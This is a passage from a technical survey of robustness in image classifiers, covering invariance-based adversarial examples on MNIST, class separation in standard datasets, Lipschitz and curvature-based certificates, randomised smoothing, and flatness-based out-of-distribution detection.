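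A lack of training data doesn't seem to explain the problem. An invertible network trained to tell apart two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, classified every point correctly. Yet in some planes, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

None of these results contradicts a certificate, because Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change.

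### What cross-entropy leaves out

They blame the cross-entropy loss for much of this. Cross-entropy rewards a network for predicting the training labels, so once one feature predicts them almost perfectly, learning a second feature hardly lowers the loss. The network can then ignore evidence that a person would consider essential.

They demonstrated this by adding shortcuts to MNIST. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge indicated the class of each training image. In another, each class had its own type of background texture. The test images had no added pixel in the first version and randomly chosen textures in the second. Every network had a training error below 1%, but the test errors were large (guessing would give an error of 90%).

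| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the class from the ignored numbers. The main network is trained both to predict the class correctly from its scores and to make the second classifier fail, which reduces the information about the class in the ignored numbers. Another term in the loss trains those numbers to follow a simple distribution, which makes training more stable.

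The theory behind this starts from the fact that an invertible network loses no information. If y is the label, x the image, s the scores and n the ignored numbers, then

I(y; x) = I(y; n) + I(y; s | n),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the last term is what s reveals once n is known. If n reveals nothing about the label, the first term is zero. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that this remains true when the test images differ from the training images. They also assume that knowing n doesn't make s more informative. This excludes cases such as two coin tosses where the label is whether the coins match, since neither coin reveals anything alone. Under these assumptions, the scores contain everything that the image reveals about the label.

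The remedy helped but left many errors. It reduced the same invertible network's error by 22 percentage points on images without the pixel and by 14 points on images with random textures. The paper's headline improvements of about 38 and 28 points use the ordinary ResNet as the baseline, so they also include the effect of changing the architecture. With the remedy, changing the ignored numbers for normal MNIST digits altered a digit's style but not its class.

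### Why bi-Lipschitz features don't prevent these errors

The invertible network kept all the information in the image, but the classifier ignored some of the numbers the network produced. With ordinary cross-entropy training, a second classifier trained only on the ignored numbers was even more accurate than the original, so those numbers contained evidence for the right class that the original classifier didn't use.

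The same can happen with bi-Lipschitz features. With a lower bound of 0.5, the 1 and the 7 from the earlier example must have features at least 1.22 apart. But a final linear layer that turns 512 features into 10 scores sends at least 502 independent directions to zero. If the features of the two digits differ only in those directions, their scores are identical, even if the features have a distortion of 1.

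A classifier has to discard some information, because it should give the same answer for every handwritten 7, whatever its slant or thickness. It makes an error when it discards a difference that determines the class. A lower bound on how much the features change with the input doesn't prevent this, because the final layer can still discard the wrong differences. But the bound makes the error easier to repair, because those differences remain in the features and a new final layer could use them.

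A detector that uses the features may also detect changes that the scores don't reflect. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed images by at least a chosen distance while keeping the network's original answer. At a Euclidean distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gave the same answer with almost full confidence, while a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images. Five people in a pilot study also found the images hard to recognise. Most of the images had become coloured noise rather than a different object, so they don't show a change from one class to another.

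Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of these images, but one based on Mahalanobis distance between features flagged all of them. The features had therefore moved away from those of familiar images even though the network's answer had not changed. When Borji designed the attack to evade the detector as well, it did so while keeping the network's original answer.

### Digits that people relabel

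If the true class changes within the certified radius, a classifier whose prediction stays constant there must be wrong on some inputs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes.

They mostly measured changes in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. With a limit of 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6, so an attacker can fade one stroke and draw another. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.4 × √784, or 11.2, so this limit allows much larger changes than the Euclidean radii discussed above do.

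For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits from other classes to find a close match, then changed the test digit's pixels to resemble that match as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new class.

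At a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. Another version of the program, which limited the number of changed pixels instead, succeeded on 55%, typically by changing about 25 pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the program's successful images to several classifiers. The table shows how often three of them agreed with people about the new class.

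| Classifier | Few pixels changed | ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | ℓ∞ limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained for ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a robust classifier | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered in the most damaging way that an attack can find within a chosen limit. All three classifiers were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. The ℓ∞ columns come from only about 20 and 40 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both robust classifiers did much worse than the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network was meant to withstand only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, so its other two results don't contradict its stated guarantee.

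They also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Its certificates came from tracking the range of values each neuron could take, not from a Lipschitz bound, but the limit on certified radii applies to both. On the program's 100 images at this radius, including the unsuccessful ones, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people on 63%. A classifier that never changed its answer would score about the same. On the 50 images altered by hand, the network agreed with people on only 12%. The proof behind the certificates was correct, but many of the images it covered no longer belonged to their original class.

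As Tramèr and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ limit in adversarial training from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often on the altered images. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

### Why one radius doesn't fit every change

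Tramèr and colleagues also give a formal argument for a trade-off. Let ε* be the distance from an image x to the nearest image of another class. They call a distance measure aligned with the task if every image in x's class is closer to x than any image of another class is. Pixel distance is not aligned, so some images in x's class lie farther from x than ε*.

Suppose training requires the prediction to stay constant within a radius ε of x. If ε is at most ε*, the requirement doesn't cover all harmless changes, and the classifier may get some of them wrong. If ε is greater than ε*, the classifier must give the wrong answer for the nearest image of another class. For example, suppose adding a stroke to a digit changes its class and produces an image at distance 2 from x, while shifting the digit sideways keeps its class and produces an image at distance 9. Any radius that covers the shift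 also covers the stroke.

By this argument, requiring a constant prediction within a fixed radius can't rule out both types of error, but a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither. A Lipschitz bound doesn't force a classifier to be too invariant either, because Lipschitz certificates give each input its own radius. If the score were the signed distance to the true class boundary, no certified radius would be too large. The risk comes from a training loss or an accuracy measure that requires the same large radius for every input.

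A better distance measure would avoid the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one example per class would be enough to classify any input, because the nearest example would always have the right class. Similarly, Brau and colleagues point out that to certify a prediction as correct, the model would need access to the true answer when it makes the prediction.

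### How excessive invariance passes ordinary tests

A classifier can be robust at too large a radius and still do well on test data if the dataset contains a misleading but robust feature. Tramèr and colleagues prove this with a constructed task. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the first number's sign in 99% of the dataset, but the two are almost unrelated outside it.

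A classifier that uses only the second number is 99% accurate on the dataset, and no change below 1 can alter its answer, so its certified accuracy is 99% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99. But any radius above 0.5 is too large, because changing the first number by 0.51, for example, changes the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be like the second number, since it helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but is probably of little use for handwritten digits in general.

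Adding suitable training data can make the shortcut less useful. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had rotated, shifted and otherwise altered, the networks' labels matched people's more often. Those trained to resist large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) trained a network on both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples, and found that the two kinds should be used at the same time, not one after the other. People labeled the altered images for that paper because an earlier program for generating them did not assign the right labels.

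Human labels are unnecessary when an algorithm can compute the correct answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tested networks that assign labels to the edges of a graph. For one architecture, networks with ordinary training wrongly changed their output on 2.91% of edits that did not change the correct answer. Training for invariance reduced this to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method.

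The drawback of invariance training appeared in 1,000 other edits that did change the right answer. In each comparison, the ordinary network responded to 179–354 edits that the invariance-trained network missed, while the reverse was true of only 6–16. The invariance-trained networks had nearly perfect scores of about 0.998 on unedited graphs, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the invariance-trained networks had seen graphs as large as the edited ones during training.

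### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on standard image datasets, because images from different classes are far apart. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels, after removing a few duplicates and badly labelled or noisy images. Half this distance is the largest radius within which a classifier can keep its predictions constant around both images in the closest pair while labelling both correctly.

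The last column of the table lists changes that can alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues reported these changes from their own experiment and earlier work.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual radius | Change that can alter what people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | – |
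| ImageNet (a subset for the distances) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.063 |

Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius r. This classifier computes the distance from an input to each class and picks the nearest class. A member of a class is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classification stays correct. This classifier's scores are Lipschitz for the same reason the signed distance function is.

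Finding such a classifier from training data is much harder. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Yang and colleagues also trained a network with access to the test images, and it reached 99.99% on them under attack. The network could therefore represent a robust solution for these images, but it couldn't learn one from the training set alone. Adding dropout to another robust training method raised its test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mainly uses 1-Lipschitz classifiers, also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters greatly.

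Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the datasets, while Tramèr and colleagues considered every image a person can label. That set is much larger and includes digits partway between a 3 and a 5, so its classes lie closer together.

On MNIST, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is too large for a classifier to be both correct and robust on every image, because the closest two images from different classes are only 0.737 apart, less than twice the radius. Most digits are farther from other classes, about 0.99 on average, which explains how a network could still certify 87% of the test images. A radius of 0.3 causes no such conflict, but people gave a different label to a fifth of the digits that a program altered by that much, so the separation between classes doesn't prove that 0.3 is safe.

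At the usual radii, Yang and colleagues have the better case. Tramèr and colleagues do not show that the class of an MNIST digit can change within 0.1, or that of a CIFAR-10 image within 0.031. But they found that even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more. That may be a side effect of the training method, since the distance argument does not imply it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also gives some support to the idea that small radii are safer. It generated metamers, different images that produce similar responses in a network, and found that limiting changes to 8/255, or 0.031, made them much less effective.

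These ℓ∞ measurements don't establish whether the classes are far enough apart for Euclidean certificates, which most Lipschitz networks provide. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the Euclidean distance is at least 0.212. Half of that is 0.106, which is less than 0.14, the smallest radius in the LipNeXt results. The true Euclidean separation is probably much larger, because different photographs differ in many pixels.

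In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple required a Euclidean change of 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible. LipNeXt's ImageNet certificates extend only to a radius of 1, so they are unlikely to cover such a replacement. Replacing a small object takes a smaller change, since repainting a patch of 3 by 3 pixels changes 27 colour values and moves the image by at most √27, or about 5.2. If the old and new colours differ by less than 0.19 in each value, the change fits within a radius of 1.

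## How fast the gradient changes, and what that does for robustness

A certified radius based on a Lipschitz bound is calculated as if the score falls at the steepest permitted rate, starting right at the input. The score may be much flatter near a particular input. If the network also has a curvature bound, the slope can steepen only gradually with distance from the input, so the certified radius may be larger.

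ReLU and GroupSort networks have bounded slopes, but they have no finite curvature bound unless they compute an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Both kinds of network consist of affine pieces, so their gradients can change only by jumping. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, and the gradient of GroupSort jumps wherever two values in a group are equal. For example, max(a, b) has gradient (1, 0) when a is larger and (0, 1) when b is larger, so its gradient jumps by √2 where a = b.

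Luo and colleagues describe the Clarke subdifferential, a set of slopes that replaces the missing gradient at a kink. For ReLU at zero, it contains every number from 0 to 1. Because no slope in the set exceeds 1, this is enough to establish the Lipschitz bound, but it does not limit how fast the slope changes.

Smooth activations avoid the ReLU's jump in slope at zero. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.25. A curvature bound does not require a second derivative everywhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives the example of ELU, which in its standard form equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. Its slope rises smoothly to 1 at zero and then stays at 1. The second derivative drops from 1 to 0 at that point, but the slope never changes by more than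 the input does, so the curvature bound is 1.

### A certificate from the local gradient

Suppose a two-class network predicts the sign of its score, which is s > 0 at the input x. Let g be the length of the gradient at x and M a curvature bound. At distance t from x, the gradient has length at most g + Mt. Adding up these slopes from 0 to r shows that the score falls by at most

gr + (M/2)r²

within distance r. The prediction cannot change while this is less than s, so the certified radius is

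r = (−g + √(g² + 2Ms)) / M.

With a score of s = 1, a Lipschitz bound of L = 1 and a local gradient of length g = 0.2, the Lipschitz radius is 1. The second-order formula gives a radius of about 1.64 when the curvature bound M is 0.5, but only about 0.43 when M is 10. The two radii are equal at M = 1.6. In general, the second-order radius is at least as large as the Lipschitz radius when M is at most 2L(L − g)/s, which is Entesari and colleagues' condition written for this case. If the local gradient already has length L, no positive curvature bound can improve on the Lipschitz radius.

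We can combine the two bounds, because the slope at distance t is at most the smaller of L and g + Mt. With M = 10, the slope could reach 1 at a distance of 0.08, where the score has fallen by at most 0.048. Losing the remaining 0.952 takes at least another 0.952 of distance, so the radius is about 1.03. Adding a curvature bound therefore never shrinks the certified radius, but a large M barely increases it.

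With more than two classes, the same calculation applies to the difference between the winning score and each rival score, and the smallest radius is the certificate. Entesari and colleagues also point out that M only needs to limit how far the gradient moves from its value at x, not how much it differs between any two inputs. They call the tightest limit with one point fixed an anchored Lipschitz constant, which can be much smaller than the ordinary one. For tanh, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant anchored at x = 2 is below 0.582.

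The same reasoning can prove that an adversarial example exists. A step of length r straight against the gradient lowers the score by at least gr − (M/2)r². If g² is at least 2Ms, the score must reach zero by

r = (g − √(g² − 2Ms)) / M.

If the score is 0.1, the gradient has length 1 and M = 0.5, the decision boundary is between 0.098 and 0.103 away. A Lipschitz bound of 2 would guarantee only that the boundary is at least 0.05 away, with no upper limit.

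Entesari and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy. Its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 (0.14) was 47.16%. They proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example within that distance, so the true robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. An ordinary gradient-based attack had already lowered that limit to 48.46%. In practice, the proofs only made it unnecessary to run the attack on those 645 images.

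### Bounding the curvature of a whole network

As with Lipschitz bounds, the curvature of a network can be built up from its layers. Suppose the first layer has Lipschitz bound L₁ and curvature bound M₁, and the second has L₂ and M₂. Entesari and colleagues show that the two together have a curvature bound of

L₂M₁ + M₂L₁².

The two terms come from the chain rule, which gives the combined Jacobian as the second layer's Jacobian times the first's. When the input moves by d, the first layer's Jacobian changes by at most M₁d, and multiplying by the second layer's Jacobian makes this at most L₂M₁d. The second layer's input moves by at most L₁d, so its Jacobian changes by at most M₂L₁d, and multiplying by the first layer's Jacobian makes this at most M₂L₁²d.

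A Lipschitz constraint on the layers therefore also limits the network's curvature. If every layer has a Lipschitz bound of 2 and a curvature bound of 1, ten layers have a combined curvature bound of 523,776. If the Lipschitz bounds are all 1, the curvature bounds add up to 10.

An earlier paper, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020), bounds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit with incoming weights w, outgoing weight a and activation σ adds aσ″(z)wwᵀ to the Hessian, where z is the unit's input. Only σ″(z) depends on the image, and for softplus it lies between 0 and 0.25. Choosing the worse end of that range for each unit gives a bound that holds for every image. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi multiply layer norms and add the results, so the bound can become very loose. The bound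 also relies on 25 rounds of power iteration, which can underestimate the norms.

They compute the radius by optimisation instead of a formula. For a chosen number η, an optimiser minimises

½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′)

over all points x′, where f is the difference between the scores of two classes. On the decision boundary f is zero, so this expression equals half the squared distance from x. Its minimum over the whole space therefore cannot exceed half the squared distance to the closest boundary point, and this gives a certified radius. An optimiser can find the minimum reliably because the first term curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction. The second curves downwards at a rate of at most |η|M, so the sum is convex when |η|M is at most 1.

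If the minimum lies on the boundary, it is the closest adversarial example. This was the case for 44% of MNIST images with two-layer networks trained with a curvature penalty, 23% with three layers and 20% with four. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

### What curvature penalties achieve

Singla and Feizi's penalty adds a multiple of the curvature bound to the training loss. The table shows its effect on sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. Certified accuracy is measured at radius 0.5, and the mean radius is calculated from 150 correctly classified images.

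| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.37% | 54.17% | 0.485 |
| 2 | Yes | 98.08% | 83.53% | 0.847 |
| 3 | No | 98.37% | 0.00% | 0.069 |
| 3 | Yes | 97.71% | 88.33% | 1.078 |
| 4 | No | 98.39% | 0.00% | 0.005 |
| 4 | Yes | 97.41% | 89.61% | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the curvature bound for deeper networks is so large that the certificates are useless. The networks themselves may still be robust. CROWN, a certification method that doesn't rely on a curvature bound, certified a mean radius of 0.195 for the same four-layer network.

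At the larger radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi combined the penalty with adversarial training. Their two-, three- and four-layer networks reached certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19%, compared with about 45% for the best rival methods, which track the range of each neuron. The lead was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, at 5.8, 4.7 and 1.5 percentage points, and it shrank with depth on both datasets.

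Unless they stated otherwise, Singla and Feizi certified predictions only against a switch to the runner-up class. A lower-scoring class could have a closer decision boundary if the predicted class's lead over it shrinks faster, so their figures may overstate how many predictions are certified against a switch to any other class.

Entesari and colleagues take the smallest radius over all rival classes and apply the approach to CIFAR-10. They compare their penalty with CRM, which trains networks to have large Lipschitz certificates, and with SLL, the 1-Lipschitz residual design described earlier.

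| Network and method | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dense layers, CRM | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Six dense layers, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| Small convolutional network, SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| Small convolutional network, SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

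The improvement over CRM is large, but the two methods also train with different losses. The SLL comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the curvature penalty, which raised certified accuracy at every radius but lowered ordinary accuracy by four points. As described earlier, changing the loss's temperature or margin can produce a similar tradeoff, so it isn't clear that the penalty gives a better one.

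All four networks are small, with one to four million parameters each. LipNeXt, with 256 million, certifies more images at each of these radii without a curvature bound. These experiments don't show whether a curvature penalty would still help at that size.

### Is it the slope or the curvature?

Rescaling the scores changes M but not the certified radii. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. Rescaling has almost no effect on this normalised curvature, so it distinguishes a network whose function curves less from one that only has smaller gradients.

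To reduce it, they replace ReLU with a centred softplus,

log((1 + e^(βx))/2) / β,

which is close to a ReLU when β is large and close to the line x/2 when β is small. Ordinary softplus can't be flattened this way, because its value at zero is log(2)/β, or about 69 when β is 0.01. Training adjusts β separately for each layer and penalises large values. The method also applies spectral normalisation to the weights and limits how much batch normalisation can stretch its input.

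Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with changes to the image of Euclidean size 0.1 and 0.2. The gradient and curvature columns describe the classification loss with respect to the input image, averaged over test images.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Under attack, 0.1 | Under attack, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
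| Low curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Most of the robustness comes from smaller gradients. Cutting the normalised curvature to about a quarter added only two points at a distance of 0.1, while the gradient penalty added more than 23. Once the gradients were small, lower curvature added another 2.3 points at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. The larger benefit at the larger distance is consistent with the second-order formula, whose curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

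CURE, the curvature regularisation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the Hessian of the loss at the training images. It estimates the Hessian from the difference between gradients at nearby points, because computing the full matrix would be too slow. Srinivas and colleagues report that the original paper found robustness similar to that of adversarial training. In their own comparison, models trained with CURE had the same average gradient length as models trained with the simple gradient penalty and almost the same accuracy under attack, so CURE's benefit there could come entirely from smaller gradients.

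The methods also differ in training time. One pass over the data took about 100 seconds with standard training, 160 with the low-curvature design, 350 with that design and a gradient penalty, and 500 with CURE or adversarial training. The robustness results are for one type of attack, and none of them is a certified guarantee.

A Lipschitz-constrained network can be robust without low curvature, although Srinivas and colleagues argue that low curvature is necessary. If nothing limits the slope, a network with high curvature can have a tiny gradient at an image and still become steep a short distance away, which makes it look robust to a gradient-based attack when it isn't. A Lipschitz bound removes this risk without limiting curvature. For example, the score 1 − |x| has no finite curvature bound, yet its certified radius at 0 is 1, exactly the distance to the decision boundary.

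### Stable gradient explanations

Low curvature has a more direct benefit when people use gradients to explain predictions. A common method highlights the pixels where the gradient is largest, to show roughly which parts of the image mattered. Earlier research had found that tiny changes to an image could completely change the explanation, and Dombrowski and colleagues traced this to large second derivatives.

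Srinivas and colleagues prove that if the normalised curvature is at most C everywhere, changing the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most rC·e^(rC) times its original length. For small changes, this is roughly rC. If we use the averages in the table for C, an input change of 0.01 could change the standard network's gradient by about 2.7 times its original length, and the gradient of the network with both penalties by about a quarter of its original length. These figures are rough because they use average curvature, while the result requires an upper bound.

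In experiments, adding random noise with lengths from 0.001 to 0.1 changed the gradients of low-curvature networks about ten times less than those of standard networks. The measurements followed the trend that rC predicts. Random noise is an easier test than a change designed to distort the explanation, although the theorem covers both.

A stable explanation can still be uninformative. A linear score has the same gradient at every image, so its gradient explanation never changes and can't show why two images received different labels.

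Srinivas and colleagues also found that the gradients and Hessians of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. This is a reason to be cautious about penalties, such as CURE, that are applied only at the training images. The penalty Srinivas and colleagues use is applied to the layers and doesn't depend on the input images.

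### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomised smoothing limits both slope and curvature, even for a classifier with kinks or sudden jumps. Let q be any score between 0 and 1, such as one that equals 1 when a network chooses "truck" and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score at x is the average of q(x + σz), where z is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength.

Moving x only shifts the centre of the Gaussian, so the derivatives of the smoothed score depend on the derivatives of the Gaussian density and not on those of q. In a direction u of length 1, let t = u·z, which is a standard Gaussian number. The first and second derivatives of the smoothed score in that direction are

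E[q(x + σz) t] / σ and E[q(x + σz)(t² − 1)] / σ².

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the slope is largest when q is 1 wherever t is positive and 0 elsewhere. The average of the positive part of t is 1/√(2π), so the slope never exceeds about 0.40/σ. The curvature is largest, at about 0.48/σ², when q is 1 wherever t is above 1 or below −1 and 0 elsewhere. It can't go below −0.48/σ², because t² − 1 has an average of zero. Singla and Feizi prove a looser curvature bound of 1/σ². Doubling σ halves the limit on the slope and quarters the limit on the curvature.

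The slope can reach 0.40/σ only where the vote is evenly split. If the smoothed score is p, the maximum of E[q(x + σz) t] is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the Gaussian density and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. This maximum falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels this maximum, so the transformed score σΦ⁻¹(p) is 1-Lipschitz. The transformed score is zero at an even split, so for two classes its value is a certified radius. With σ = 1 and 90% of the votes, this radius is 1.28, while the general slope limit of 0.40 gives 1.00. With 99.9% of the votes, the radii are 3.09 and 1.25, respectively.

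This smoothness can remove distinctions that the original classifier made correctly. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 on a line and the other occupies the rest. With σ = 1, only 38% of noisy copies of an input at the centre fall inside the interval, so the smoothed classifier never predicts the first class. With σ = 0.25, about 95% fall inside, so it predicts the first class there.

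### Why full sensitivity and smoothness conflict

A score with a gradient of length 1 everywhere makes full use of a Lipschitz bound of 1. If the gradient also changes continuously, the score can only be affine, so its decision boundary is flat. The proof needs only the Lipschitz condition and some geometry:

1. Let f have a continuous gradient of length 1 on the whole space. Then f is 1-Lipschitz.
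2. Start at any point x and keep moving in the direction of the gradient at speed 1. Since the gradient is continuous, such a path exists, by a theorem of Peano. After time t, f has risen by exactly t.
3. The path has length t, so its end is at most t away from x. But f is 1-Lipschitz and has changed by t, so the end is also at least t away. The path is therefore a straight line. If v is the gradient at x, then f(x + tv) = f(x) + t. Following the path backwards shows that this holds for negative t as well.
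4. Take any other point y. The Lipschitz condition gives f(x) + t − f(y) ≤ ‖x + tv − y‖. As t grows, the right-hand side approaches t + v·(x − y), so f(x) − f(y) ≤ v·(x − y).
5. Letting t go to minus infinity gives the opposite inequality. Therefore f(y) = f(x) + v·(y − x) for every y, which is an affine function.

A curved boundary therefore forces either a kink or a weaker gradient somewhere. For a circle of radius 1, the signed distance ‖x‖ − 1 has full slope everywhere except at the centre, where it has a kink. One can round off the kink with the score

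√(‖x‖² + ε²) − √(1 + ε²),

which has the same boundary. With ε = 0.1, the curvature bound is 10 and the gradient shrinks to zero at the centre. The size of the score there is 0.905 instead of 1, so the Lipschitz certificate loses about a tenth of the radius. The second-order formula alone gives only 0.43, and using both bounds gives 0.955. A smaller ε brings the Lipschitz certificate closer to 1 but raises the curvature bound, which is 1/ε.

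The shape of the decision boundary also limits how low the curvature bound can be. If the boundary is a circle of radius R, the gradients on opposite sides have opposite directions. If both have length 1, they differ by 2 over a distance of 2R, so the curvature bound must be at least 1/R. A tightly curved boundary therefore requires a high curvature bound, small gradients at the boundary, or both.

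The theorem covers the whole space, but real images occupy a bounded box of pixel values. Inside such a box, a smooth score can have full slope everywhere and a curved boundary; one example is the distance to a point outside the box. Full slope everywhere is impossible, however, if one class fills a region completely surrounded by the other, because the score then has a maximum or minimum inside that region, where its gradient is zero.

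The theorem also applies only to functions with a single output. The cosine–sine activation described earlier, which maps x to (cos x, sin x), is far from affine, yet its slope has length 1 everywhere and its curvature bound is only 1. A network can therefore keep full slope and low curvature in its hidden layers, but the two conflict again when it reduces its features to one score.

Brau and colleagues note that a distance function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions are kinks, and GroupSort networks can come close to such a function because they have kinks too. Networks with smooth activations can have useful curvature bounds, but only by giving up some slope. A designer who wants certificates has to choose between favouring slope and favouring curvature bounds, and favouring slope has so far given better results on CIFAR-10.

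### Flatness as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

Recent work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection also uses the words "flatness" and "curvature", but for different quantities. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Park, Jung and colleagues first measured how sharply a trained network's loss curves when its weights change and the images stay fixed. The loss was flatter for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights averaged 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on similar but unfamiliar ones and 3,417 on very different ones. The order was the same for the other three training datasets.

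Computing this curvature for every image is slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses a cheaper quantity. It takes the energy, log Σ exp(zᵢ), where the zᵢ are the class scores, and measures how sharply it curves as the features change. The final layer is linear, so this curvature depends only on its weights and on the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the sum of the second derivatives is

p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

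where p is the probability of the first class and w₁ and w₂ are the two rows of weights. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the prediction is evenly split and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The basic score is therefore largely a measure of how undecided the classifier is, weighted by how different the competing classes are. FOLD also partly normalises the length of the features, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Park and colleagues report that it improves the average AUROC by 1.63% over earlier methods and runs about as fast as an ordinary prediction.

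These results are not evidence that low curvature with respect to the input helps detection. The experiments used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which normally use ReLU activations. Such a network's class scores are affine around almost every image, so their second derivatives with respect to the pixels are zero for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The differences that Park and colleagues measured must come from the weights, the features and the softmax probabilities.

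Very low input curvature could be harmful in a detector that relies on the score itself. An affine score keeps increasing in one direction, so some of the inputs farthest from the training data get the highest scores. A score that is high on the training data and low on every side of it must switch from rising to falling somewhere, either at a kink or across a region where the gradient is weaker.
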